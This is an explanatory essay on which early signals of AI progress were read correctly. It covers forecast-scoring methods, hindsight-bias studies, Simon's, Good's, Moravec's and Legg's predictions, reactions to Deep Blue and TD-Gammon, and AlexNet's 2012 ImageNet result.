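# Which early signals of major AI advances were read correctly at the time, and by whom

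## What it takes to have read a signal correctly

The public has learned of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly through individual results, such as a program beating a strong chess player, a system labeling photographs with fewer errors than its rivals, or a model writing a page of readable prose. Since the 1950s, people have argued over whether such results were the start of something large or tricks that would go no further. Enough time has passed to check many of these opinions against what happened.

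A signal is a result from which people could have correctly inferred something about what AI would soon be able to do. A reading is a dated statement about what a result implied, made before anyone knew the outcome. A false alarm is a reading that a result was the start of an advance, when that advance did not come or came much later than stated.

When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late 2022, leading AI systems could not reliably pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine. Three years later they could, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Almost every such change had been predicted by someone. But if enough people make confident predictions, a few will be right whatever happens, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of judgement until one knows more about how the person made it.

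### Networks, compute and benchmarks

Most of the disputed results since 2012 came from neural networks. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely inspired by the brain's neurons, that pass numbers to one another along connections. The strengths of those connections are among the network's parameters, and the number of parameters is a common measure of its size. During training, the network works through a large collection of examples, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the parameters after errors so that later attempts are slightly better.

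Loss measures how badly a model predicts its data, and training is the process of reducing it. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes most of the past decade's advances to larger training runs, and more recent gains to models that spend longer on each problem. Anyone judging where a method was heading therefore had good reason to ask how much compute a result had taken and how much more somebody could afford to buy.

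A language model is a network trained to predict the next piece of text. Given the words "the ship sailed into the", a good one puts a high probability on "harbour" and almost none on "because". A lower loss means better predictions, but it does not directly measure which new tasks the model can do.

Researchers compare AI systems using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions or tasks. Benchmark scores can mislead if the test questions were in the training data, because the model may be repeating answers it has already seen. This is called data contamination. Even without contamination, a score can overstate how useful a system is, because real work contains unfamiliar software, unusual problems and long chains of steps that a simplified test leaves out.

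### Three judgements inside one opinion

A person who reacts to a new result usually answers several questions at once, often without noticing: whether the result is real, whether the method will go further, and how soon consequences will follow. Someone can be right about one and wrong about another, and much of the disagreement over AI results comes from people answering different questions.

A sceptic may doubt that a result is real because the test questions were in the training data, the demonstration was hand-picked, or the task was much easier than it looked. The sceptic may be right and still learn little about the future, since a sound demonstration can follow a flawed one.

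A real result can also lead nowhere. Luke Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many old AI forecasts to their original texts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a research funder, collected accounts of this from the 1970s. The computer scientist Danny Hillis recalled that the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology was in "explosive growth" when he visited as a first-year student in 1974. By the time he joined it as a graduate student a few years later, the problems looked harder, and the simple demonstrations had "turned out to be just that". The programs had worked, but their methods did not work on larger, messier problems.

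Timing has to be judged separately, and the judgement depends on which date was forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, distinguishes the date when a capability first exists, the date when people build it into widely used products, and the date when it measurably changes productivity, labour markets or security. These dates can be decades apart. In American manufacturing, productivity gains across the sector came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. The gap between a capability and its use can also be short, as when ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Sarma and colleagues give the example of a researcher who predicts artificial general intelligence by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Artificial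 general intelligence here means AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can, and both forecasts could be right because they refer to different dates.

A doubter who wrote that a new model would not change office work within five years has not been proved wrong merely because later models passed difficult exams. Likewise, an enthusiast who foresaw that a method would improve but expected it too soon deserves no credit for the timing.

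### Tests for a correct reading

To credit someone with reading a signal correctly, one needs to know whether their statement was dated and public before the outcome, whether it was specific enough to be proved wrong, whether it got the cause right as well as the result, and how many false alarms the same person raised.

Early AI forecasts show how much specificity matters. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of the field, wrote in 1967 that "within a generation" the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". Neither phrase sets a point at which a reader could call the forecast wrong. The mathematician I. J. Good was more specific. In 1962 Good guessed that a machine able to set off an explosive development in science would arrive in 1978, and estimated its cost. By 1970 Good had moved the date for an "ultraintelligent" machine to about 1994, give or take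 ten years. Both dates were badly wrong, but they were specific enough for anyone to see that. John McCarthy, another founder, said in 1977 that the work still needed conceptual breakthroughs and would take "five to 500 years". That was an honest statement of ignorance, but the range was so wide that almost nothing that happened in McCarthy's lifetime could have counted against it.

The test of cause is harder to apply, because many people predicted an outcome without giving a reason. Suppose somebody expects a program to win a tournament because its makers have consulted better players, but it wins because they gave it a hundred times more compute. The prediction was correct, but that person will now look for expert advice in the next program and miss the one whose makers have simply bought more machines. A correct account of the cause applies to new cases, which is most of what makes a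 reading useful. Somebody who names the right cause but is several years out on the date still deserves partial credit.

### Counting hits and false alarms together

The remaining test is whether the person also raised false alarms. Someone who announces a breakthrough every month will be right in the month it comes, so a fair measure must reward hits and penalize misses. The logarithmic score does both. A forecaster who gave probability *p* to what actually happened scores log₂ *p* bits. A forecaster who was certain and right scores zero. All other scores are negative, and lower is worse.

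Two hypothetical forecasters, Vera and Paul, see a laboratory publish a striking result and estimate the chance that a much stronger system will follow within two years. Vera says 40% and Paul says 10%. If it does, Vera scores log₂ 0.4, or −1.32, and Paul scores log₂ 0.1, or −3.32. Vera scores exactly two bits more because she gave the event four times the probability, and each doubling is worth one bit.

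If the system does not arrive, Vera and Paul are scored on the probability they gave to that outcome. Vera gave it 60% and scores −0.74. Paul gave it 90% and scores −0.15, which puts him ahead by only 0.58 bits. One hit therefore keeps Vera ahead of Paul through three false alarms, but a fourth puts her behind.

Suppose they face ten such results, and give the same answers every time:

| Advances that came, out of ten | Vera's total (40% each time) | Paul's total (10% each time) | Who leads, in bits |
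|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −7.37 | −1.52 | Paul by 5.85 |
| 1 | −7.95 | −4.69 | Paul by 3.26 |
| 2 | −8.54 | −7.86 | Paul by 0.68 |
| 3 | −9.12 | −11.03 | Vera by 1.91 |
| 4 | −9.71 | −14.20 | Vera by 4.49 |

If only one of the results leads to a major advance, people will remember that Vera took it seriously and Paul didn't, even though Paul forecast better across all the results. Vera forecasts better than Paul if more than about 23% of the results lead to major advances.

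The score heavily penalizes false certainty. An enthusiast who says 99% every time gains about 3.3 bits on Paul with each hit and loses about 6.5 with each miss, so he needs roughly two hits per miss to match him. Someone who says 100% and is wrong scores minus infinity. A forecaster who believes 40% but says 80% to sound decisive should expect to lose about half a bit per question. The usual loss of a language model is the same formula with the sign reversed, averaged over a large body of text. A model that gave the correct next word a probability of one quarter has a loss of two bits on that word.

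Most people who commented on AI results gave no probabilities, so nobody can compute their scores. The arithmetic still shows why we should judge them on all their statements, including the forgotten ones. A single event is not enough. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, in *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, asked who could refute a claim that the chance of thermonuclear war in the 1960s had been zero, or 7%, or 98.6%. Since no war came, only an estimate of 100% has been proved wrong. Even over a long run of statements, some of the people with the best records may have been lucky.

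### Hindsight bias, and why dates matter

Fischhoff's paper is better known for its experiments on hindsight bias, the tendency of people who know how something turned out to believe it was more predictable than it was. This bias is one reason a reading needs a date.

In the first experiment Fischhoff gave students a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. The passage on that war included facts that favored different outcomes, such as the small number of the Gurkas, their skill in mountain fighting, and the British officers who "learned caution only after sharp reverses". One group of students read only this. Each of four other groups read the same passage with an added last sentence that reported a different outcome as true: a British victory, a Gurka victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace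 settlement. Three of those four endings were false. All the students then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the passage.

People who had read no ending gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. False endings also had this effect, with a report of a Gurka victory raising its estimated probability from 21.3% to 38.4%. Across six versions of the experiment, with four endings each, reporting an outcome raised its estimated probability in all 24 comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Fischhoff (1974) wrote in *Hindsight*, a plainer account of the same work, that knowing something had happened roughly doubled people's estimates of the odds that it would happen.

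The ending also changed which facts seemed important. In one version, students rated the relevance of the officers' hard-won caution at 4.28 on a seven-point scale when given no ending, and at 5.78 when told the British had won. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter, whom Fischhoff quotes, had noticed the same thing when studying the attack on Pearl Harbor: "After the event, of course, a signal is always crystal clear." Anyone looking back over decades of AI papers has the same difficulty, because the few that led to advances now stand out from hundreds that looked much like them at the time.

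Some of this adjustment can be reasonable. If half the balls drawn from an urn so far were blue and the next one is blue, an observer should raise their estimate of the share of blue balls. The error is not noticing that one's opinion has changed. To test for it, Fischhoff told new groups of students an outcome and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Knowing the outcome still raised the probability they gave it by 9.2 points. The increase was 8.7 points when he asked others to guess the answers of students who had not known the ending. Historians face the same task as this last group when they judge what other people could have foreseen.

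Later attempts to repeat this work have given mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, a record kept by researchers who promote replication, lists one success and two failures. In 2021, Chen and colleagues found a considerable difference of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference; when they pooled all their comparisons, the effect was 0.12. The other failure, by Pinto in 2024, is reported in almost the same words and may well have used the same participants. The size of the effect in short stories about strangers is therefore uncertain. The broader literature is more consistent. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviews studies that found the bias in medical diagnosis, court judgments, patent evaluation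 and the writing of history. Warning people about the bias has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct their earlier point of view might reduce it.

The most relevant experiment for AI forecasts tested memory. In *I Knew It Would Happen*, Fischhoff and Beyth (1974) describe how, before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972, they asked Israeli students to estimate the probability of fifteen possible events on each trip, such as Nixon meeting Mao. Weeks or months later, they unexpectedly asked the same students to recall their estimates. For events the students believed had happened, about three quarters of them tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they actually had. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months. A line fitted to the typical answers implies that a student who had given an event a 20% chance would, after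 it happened, remember having given it about 61%. The sample was small, and only about half the students were in class for the second round, though the researchers contacted others by post. Still, the students misremembered within months, even though they had written their estimates down and had no reputation at stake.

A text from the time, read in full, is better evidence that someone saw at once what a famous result meant than even a sincere recollection ten years later. Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years is a standard example of early overconfidence. Muehlhauser reread the passage and found that Simon also expected people to keep their greatest advantage in jobs such as manual work in rough surroundings, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face service. The forecast was still optimistic, but the full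 passage makes it less clear that Simon expected a machine with general human-level intelligence.

Second-hand reports are worse evidence of what someone predicted than what that person published at the time. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as predicting a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and the article contained obvious errors, such as calling Alan Turing "Ronald Turing". In an interview published in 1997, Minsky recalled sharing McCarthy's view that success might take four to four hundred years, but the earliest text Muehlhauser could find in which Minsky endorsed that range dates from 1981. Neither the magazine nor the recollection establishes what Minsky expected in 1970, so the vague sentence Minsky published in 1967 remains the better evidence.

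## Forecasts from computing power, and computer chess, 1957–2011

Between 1957 and 2011, most people who predicted when machines would become intelligent used one of two methods. Some assumed that programs would keep improving at the same pace. Others estimated how much calculation a brain performs and worked out when a computer that powerful would be affordable. Chess offered a test of both methods, because it had a world champion and everyone would know when a machine beat him.

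### Simon's ten years and Good's twenty

In 1957 Herbert Simon gave a lecture to operations researchers, written with Allen Newell, that made four predictions for the next ten years. A computer would be world chess champion, unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem, and one would write music that critics found aesthetically valuable. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs. *1957 when machines that think learn and create arrived* (2020), a post on the Conversable Economist blog, reprints long passages of the lecture.

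Simon extrapolated from a handful of working programs and how quickly new ones were appearing. One program could learn to tell two written characters apart. Another, which Simon and Newell had written with J. C. Shaw, proved mathematical theorems. Others designed small electric motors, composed counterpoint, played a fair game of checkers or played rudimentary chess. Simon warned the audience that successful programs were "still very few".

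A computer first beat the world champion in a match in 1997, forty years after Simon predicted it would happen within ten. The theorem took about as long. In 1996 a program called EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years. Simon was also wrong about how a computer would win at chess. His lecture was about heuristic programs, which use rules of thumb to consider a few promising options, as people do, but the machine that won in 1997 examined 200 million positions a second. Simon stood by his predictions. In an email exchange with Rapaport (Rapaport and Simon, 1998), he called them "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons.

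I. J. Good made his first estimate in 1959, two years after Simon's lecture. In a passage that Muehlhauser quotes, Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, if it came within a century at all. That gives a range of about 1972 to 1989, and no such machine existed by 1989.

In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) started from the brain, which he said had about ten billion neurons, and noted that electronics could handle information much faster. The lecture discussed the perceptron, an early neural network that Frank Rosenblatt hoped would recognise shapes without being programmed with their definitions. Good thought it might be possible to copy the brain's structure without understanding it. He argued for starting with random connections, because a large enough random network would contain every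 circuit it might need. But the evidence was thin, as Good had heard that Rosenblatt considered even his own newest mathematics incorrect, and knew of no proper report of the experiments.

Modern neural networks start from random parameters and learn from examples, so Good came closer than Simon to describing the kind of machine that eventually worked, although his date was less accurate. Many of their colleagues were more cautious. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, which Muehlhauser also reports, 27% expected human-level systems within 20 years, while 42% correctly thought they would take more than 50.

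### Moravec's calculation

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, thought the founders of AI had badly underestimated how much computing power they needed. His first forecasts on this basis were false alarms. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976), he estimated that the brain was about a million times as powerful as the PDP-10, then the standard computer in AI laboratories. He expected the price of computing to fall a hundredfold in five years and tenfold in the next five, which would make human equivalence possible for about a million dollars in ten years.

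Moravec listed his changes of mind in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). The entries for 1974 and the late 1970s in this table are based on that recollection.

| When he made it | Estimate for the brain, operations per second | Machine he had in mind | When he expected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 1 trillion | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars | About 1984 |
| 1976–78 | About a million PDP-10s | A million-dollar computer | About 1986–88 |
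| Late 1970s | Not restated | A supercomputer, given an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | About 2000 |
| 1988 | 10 trillion | A $10 million supercomputer; a $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 |
| 1998 | 100 trillion | A home computer | Before 2030 |

The 1988 figures come from Moravec's book *Mind Children*, which people often misreport. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, Yudkowsky (2021) has an imaginary Moravec predict strong AI for "2010 or thereabouts". In the book, Moravec gave 2010 as the date for a supercomputer with enough power for it. The relevant section was headed "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028.

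Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) gives the fullest version of the calculation. It starts with the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because robot vision programs did a similar job and he knew how much computing they needed. The retina detects edges and movements in about a million small patches of the image roughly ten times a second, or ten million detections a second. A program needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS (millions of instructions per second).

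The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Moravec assumed that nerve tissue does about the same amount of useful calculation per unit of volume everywhere, and multiplied:

1,000 MIPS × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS, or 100 trillion instructions a second.

The date then depends on how fast computers improve. In 1998 AI programs typically had about 500 MIPS and needed 200,000 times as much, or between 17 and 18 doublings. If power at a given price doubled every year, an affordable machine would arrive around 2016. Doubling every 18 months gives 2024, and every two years gives 2033. Moravec had seen the doubling time shrink from two years to one, and predicted that the machine would arrive "before 2030".

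The weakest step in Moravec's estimate is scaling up from the retina to the whole brain. In a commentary on the paper, Anders Sandberg objected that the retina is unusually specialised and flat. By number of neurons, the brain is only 1,000 to 10,000 times as large as the retina, which would lower the total to between 1 and 10 million MIPS. (Sandberg wrote that this made Moravec's figure too small, but in fact it makes the figure too large.) Counting signals between groups of cells in the cortex, Sandberg got 10 billion MIPS. These estimates differ by a factor of up to 10,000, or about 13 doublings. If computing power doubles every 18 months, that difference shifts the forecast date by only about 20 years.

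Moravec also cited Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, as support. An ordinary computer used about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so Deep Blue's speed of 200 million positions a second was equivalent to about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his figure for the brain. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but he had no independent estimate of that fraction and could have found a tenth or a hundredth plausible too.

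The hardware forecasts turned out well. By Moravec's account, Virginia Tech had a machine in 2004 that cost about $6 million and ran at over 10 trillion operations a second, well before the date forecast in *Mind Children*. In 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card that performs about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second. These operations are simpler and more uniform than the general-purpose instructions Moravec was counting, but they make up most of the computation in neural networks.

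Moravec's figure is for the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and gives little indication of how much computing is needed to produce one. Training GPT-3, a large language model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations. A computer with the power Moravec attributed to the brain would need some 32 years for that, and a thousand of them would need under two weeks. Moravec foresaw this arrangement. He wrote that supercomputers "at the factory", perhaps a thousand times as powerful as a robot's own computer, would learn from large training sets, and that their makers would copy the results into many cheaper machines. He was less perceptive about the method, saying in his reply to Sandberg that more specialised designs seemed "much superior" to neural nets for robots.

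Moravec claimed more broadly that progress in AI follows the computing power available to researchers. He estimated that AI programs had about 1 MIPS in both 1960 and 1990, because research groups multiplied and bought cheaper machines. Chess was an exception because manufacturers lent their best computers for the publicity, and chess programs improved steadily throughout. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, asked how Moravec knew that computing power was the limit in other areas of AI. Hanson argued that many researchers had chosen problems where they thought the limit was how much a program knew, and that faster chips would not supply this knowledge. Moravec answered that most human skill is unconscious and needs both trillions of operations a second and trillions of bytes of knowledge. Hanson's question was a good one, and it was eventually answered by programs that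 used computing power to acquire knowledge from enormous amounts of text.

### Lizards, mice and monkeys

Moravec compared each stage of progress to an animal with a nervous system of matching power. By this measure, a 100-MIPS robot vehicle had the mental power of a housefly. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) expected machines with the senses and movement of a reptile to be possible within a decade. By the end of the 1990s he had moved the date to 2010. *Rise of the Robots* forecast person-sized robots with lizard-like minds that could vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. Generations comparable to mice and monkeys would follow, about a decade apart according to his 1999 book *Robot*.

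| Level | Computing power (MIPS) | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insect | 10–100 | Already reached in the 1990s | Vehicles steered themselves on highways; robots followed set routes in factories |
| Lizard | 5,000 | 2010 | Vacuum cleaners that mapped rooms were on sale; no robot did general chores |
| Mouse | 100,000 | 2020 | Computers passed this speed early; no household robot learned its chores through reward |
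| Monkey | 5 million | 2030 | Graphics cards reached this speed in the 2010s |
| Human | 100 million | 2040 | Affordable hardware came close in 2022 |

Moravec had begun to revise his dates within a few years. In *Robots*, an undated talk apparently from the early 2000s, he predicted the lizard-like robot for 2020, but no such robot had appeared by then either.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen wrote that Moravec's forecasts were "holding up", with computing cheap enough for insect-level systems in the 2010s and for the first sub-human ones in the 2020s. This summary is generous, because Moravec thought ordinary computers had already caught up with insects in the 1990s, but it is fair as a judgement on the price of hardware.

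Moravec's animal comparisons were of little help in predicting what machines could do. In 1995, a vehicle steered itself for more than 95% of a trip across the United States, which no housefly could do, but it could not find food or escape from a predator. Moravec also got the order wrong. He expected machines to move about and handle objects like a lizard, then learn like a mouse, and finally reason like a person. Instead, computers wrote essays and solved mathematical problems before any robot could reliably dust an unfamiliar living room.

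Moravec had said it would count against him if robots still lacked an animal or human skill once their computers matched the whole brain. Housework in unfamiliar homes was such a skill in 2022. A defender could answer, probably correctly, that robots lacked examples to learn from, whereas language models had the internet, but this would mean that computing power was not the only limit.

### Reactions to Deep Blue

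The builders of chess machines had better grounds for their forecasts than Simon did, because players have numerical ratings and chess programs had been gaining points for decades. In *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990) described how computers had beaten novices, then masters, then grandmasters, and asked whether Kasparov would be next. Some of them later built Deep Blue at IBM. Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 and beat him 3.5 to 2.5 in May 1997.

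Well-informed people had expected otherwise. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, a 1979 book about minds and machines, Douglas Hofstadter speculated that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and might say it was bored and would rather talk about poetry. Davis, in *Retrospective Review of Godel, Escher, Bach*, recalled finding this far-fetched even in 1979, though he said hindsight might be deceiving him. After the 1996 match, the AI researcher Drew McDermott told his students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players. He admitted the mistake in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (1997), within days of the second match.

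Hofstadter changed his view of chess once Deep Blue was winning games. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he said during the first match, according to a report in The Spokesman-Review. He now thought a machine could play chess without thinking, just as people can fly without flapping wings. McDermott used the same comparison to argue the opposite. He agreed that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but said that denying it thought about chess was like denying that an airplane flies because its wings don't flap. Although they agreed about how the machine worked, they disagreed about whether thinking has to be done the way humans do it.

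Others saw no wider lesson. In the same newspaper report, the philosopher John Searle called Deep Blue "a hunk of junk that somebody's designed". Johnson, in *Man Still Most Interesting Computer*, wrote that it was easy to dismiss the result by saying Kasparov might as well have tried to outrun a train, but still found the match eerie. Several commentators said such methods would fail at Go.

Kasparov was among those who saw a milestone. In *The Day That I Sensed a New Kind of Intelligence* (1996), he dated his "first glimpse of artificial intelligence" to a pawn sacrifice in the first game of the 1996 match. In *The implications of Deep Blue vs Kasparov* (Seirawan, Simon and Munakata, 1997), Simon and Toshinori Munakata drew lessons for AI from Deep Blue's progress and expected powerful applications to follow.

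Deep Blue's builders did not claim it was intelligent. They credited its play to a library of openings and endings, scoring rules tuned with grandmasters, and speed. Moravec thought this would become a pattern, and that the engineers who knew advanced robots best would be "the last to admit they have real minds", because they would see only the mechanism inside. Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, was an exception. In 2022 he became one of the first people to declare publicly that a language model was sentient, after testing it.

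The sceptics were right about Deep Blue itself. Its special chips could only play chess, and its scoring rules were of no use for reading or seeing. But the sceptics missed the trend behind it. Moravec pointed out that chess programs had gone from hopeless to world champion in forty years with a handful of good ideas and a ten-million-fold increase in the number of positions they could search. That was a reason to ask which other problems could be solved with more computing, but few of the people arguing about whether Deep Blue could think asked this.

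### TD-Gammon

Five years before Kasparov's defeat, Gerald Tesauro, also at IBM, built a backgammon program called TD-Gammon. It drew far less attention, though its methods were closer to those of later AI.

TD-Gammon was a small neural network that took in a position and estimated the chance of winning from it. To choose a move, the program tried the legal moves and picked the one that led to the best estimate. It started with random parameters and played both sides of every game. After each move, a rule called temporal-difference learning adjusted the previous estimate slightly towards the new one:

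new estimate for a position = old estimate + *a* × (estimate for the next position − old estimate)

Here *a* is a small number that sets the speed of learning. If the network estimated its chance of winning at 55% and then, one move later, at 60%, an *a* of 0.1 would raise the first estimate to 55.5%. At the end of the game, the actual result replaced the next estimate. Over many games, information about who won spread back from the last moves to the first.

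An early version was given only the rules and the raw position. After 300,000 games against itself, it played about as well as Tesauro's previous program, which had learned from expert moves and used hand-designed features. Tesauro then added such features to the new program. A version that had played 1.5 million games lost to Bill Robertie, a former world champion, by a single point over 40 games. Experts changed how they played some opening rolls after studying its choices.

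Arthur Samuel's checkers program of the 1950s had already learned from play, adjusting its own scoring rules, and, as Moravec noted, had beaten the Connecticut champion, Robert Nealey. TD-Gammon went further because its neural network could learn for itself what mattered in a position. It was a better signal than Deep Blue of how future systems would acquire their skills, though Deep Blue better demonstrated what a large amount of computing could achieve.

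There were sound reasons at the time to doubt that TD-Gammon's success would carry over to other games. Researchers who tried the same approach on chess and Go in the 1990s had much less success. In 1997 Jordan Pollack and Alan Blair trained a respectable backgammon network by a far cruder method, making random changes and keeping those that won, and suggested that much of TD-Gammon's success was due to the game itself. Dice push a program into positions it would never choose, so it keeps exploring. A forecast in 1992 that self-play would soon master Go would have been wrong, because that took another quarter of a century.

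### Legg's forecasts, 2009–2011

Shane Legg, a New Zealand researcher who had written a doctoral thesis on machine intelligence, combined the argument from computing power with an argument about learning. In a December 2009 blog post, he named 2025 as the most likely year for roughly human-level AI, with an average of 2028 and a 90% chance of arrival between 2018 and 2036. Forecasts based on the brain were already familiar. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) had made a case for expecting superhuman AI within the first third of the 21st century. Legg has said that a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil first persuaded him that exponential growth in computing would matter.

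Legg also argued in his post that neuroscientists were finding a sensible design for a general learning machine in the brain. This design included a system for learning from reward that worked much like temporal-difference learning, the rule in TD-Gammon. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague had provided good evidence for this similarity in 1997, when they showed that certain neurons in monkeys signal the gap between expected and actual reward, as the rule requires. Leading researchers told Legg that they would understand the reward system within ten years, but he thought the cortex would be harder.

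In 2010 he co-founded the AI company DeepMind, so he was now forecasting something he was also trying to build. In a 2011 interview, he gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. His median estimate had hardly changed, but he now thought a long delay much more likely.

At the end of 2011, Legg repeated the 2025 and 2028 figures and added a shorter-term forecast that an impressive "proto-AGI" would appear within eight years. It would be a single system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language, nearly all of it learned. Nobody had built one by the end of 2019. DeepMind's Gato, released in 2022, could caption images, chat, play video games and stack blocks with a robot arm, but it could not process sound.

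Legg used a log-normal distribution for his main forecast, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail of late dates. If the curve starts at the beginning of 2012, peaks at 2025 and has its average at 2028, it gives about even odds of human-level AI by the end of 2026. The absence of human-level AI at that point would therefore be only mild evidence against his forecast.

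## Neural networks that recognised images and learned Atari games, 2012–2014

When Legg repeated his forecast at the end of 2011, computers were still poor at naming objects in ordinary photographs. Less than a year later, a neural network was suddenly much better at it. Large companies bid for its three creators within two months, but many vision researchers took another year to decide how important the result was.

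### ImageNet and AlexNet

ImageNet is a collection of about 14 million photographs, each labelled with one of nearly 22,000 categories. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist then at Princeton, began work on it in 2007. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* reports that a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far", because few people thought the programs of the time would benefit from so many pictures. Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that undergraduates would need more than 18 years to label the images. They finished in about two years by paying workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

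In 2010 Li's team started a yearly contest to get researchers to use the collection. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories and had to label new ones. From 2011 the organisers kept the correct labels for the new photographs secret so that nobody could train a program on the answers (Russakovsky, 2014). A program made five guesses per photograph and was wrong only if all five missed. The best error rate was 28% in 2010 and 26% in 2011, according to *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge 2012*, the slides Deng, Berg and colleagues (2012) prepared for that year's workshop. After the second contest, Li wondered whether her critics had been right.

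Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto won in 2012 with a neural network now called AlexNet. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up. On the test's 100,000 photographs, AlexNet made about 11,000 fewer mistakes, far more than luck could explain. At the previous year's pace, the field would have needed about five years to improve as much.

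AlexNet was a convolutional network. Each unit in the first layer takes input from a small patch of the image, and units across the image share the same parameters, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Later layers combine edges into textures, parts and whole objects. Yann LeCun had developed such networks about two decades earlier to read handwritten digits. AlexNet had 60 million parameters, compared with 60,000 in his 1998 version, but the designs were otherwise similar.

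Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton trained the network in five to six days on two GTX 580 graphics cards, a model sold for video games (*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, 2012). The cards cost about $500 each when new, and together could do some 3 trillion operations a second, about a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain. Two newer techniques helped. In the first, most units used the function *f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*), which leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A small test network learned six times faster with this function than with the usual S-shaped curve. The second, dropout, switches off a random half of the units in some layers at each training step, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples.

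The 15.3% figure came from averaging the predictions of seven networks, two of which had first been trained on the whole ImageNet collection. A single network trained only on the contest's data had an error rate of 18.2% and would still have won by eight percentage points.

### Earlier evidence from speech recognition

People who followed speech recognition had less reason to be surprised. In 2009 Hinton's group trained a neural network to recognise speech on Nvidia graphics cards, and it worked better than Hinton expected. He later recalled that he told a thousand researchers at a conference to buy the cards, then asked Nvidia for a free one, and that the company refused. By 2012 Microsoft, Google and IBM had all tested deep networks in their speech recognisers.

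In the older methods for both speech and vision, experts decided which features of a sound or image a program should measure, and only the last stage learned from labelled examples. LeCun (2013), in slides from July of that year, dated the end of this approach to 2011 in speech and 2012 in object recognition. The change in speech was therefore a signal for vision, but an uncertain one, because photographs vary in ways that recordings do not and neural networks had failed on large images before.

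### What vision researchers doubted

The Toronto team presented its result at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision in Florence, which VideoLectures' *12th European Conference on Computer Vision (ECCV), Firenze 2012* (2012) dates to 7 October. The organisers were restrained in their slides, where they listed convolutional networks as the promising technique of 2012, beside those of the two previous years, and asked whether to hold the contest again. But according to a later book by the journalist Cade Metz, LeCun stood up after the talk and called AlexNet "an unequivocal turning point in the history of computer vision". LeCun was right, but he had spent much of his career on this kind of network and had good reason to welcome its success.

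The doubters accepted that the result was real but questioned whether the method would work on other tasks. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, recalled that the workshop "vigorously debated" whether success at labelling whole images would carry over to object detection. Detection requires a program to find every object of certain kinds in a picture and draw a box around each. The standard detection test, PASCAL VOC, also had far fewer labelled images than ImageNet, probably too few to train a network with 60 million parameters.

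AlexNet had also won the contest's second task, which required programs to draw a box around an object as well as label it, and this was already some evidence against the doubters. But the task allowed five guesses per image and did not require a program to find everything in a crowded scene. Some ordinary objects also remained very hard. On average, all the 2012 entries together got ladles wrong 88% of the time.

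Girshick and colleagues tested the doubt, which one of them, Jitendra Malik of the University of California, Berkeley, had shared. Their system, R-CNN, used an existing method to pick out about 2,000 regions of a picture that might contain an object. It stretched each region to a fixed size and ran it through a network like AlexNet, which turned it into a list of 4,096 numbers. Simple classifiers then used those numbers to label the region as a dog, a bus or something else. Because detection data was scarce, the researchers first trained the network on ImageNet and then adjusted it on the smaller detection set.

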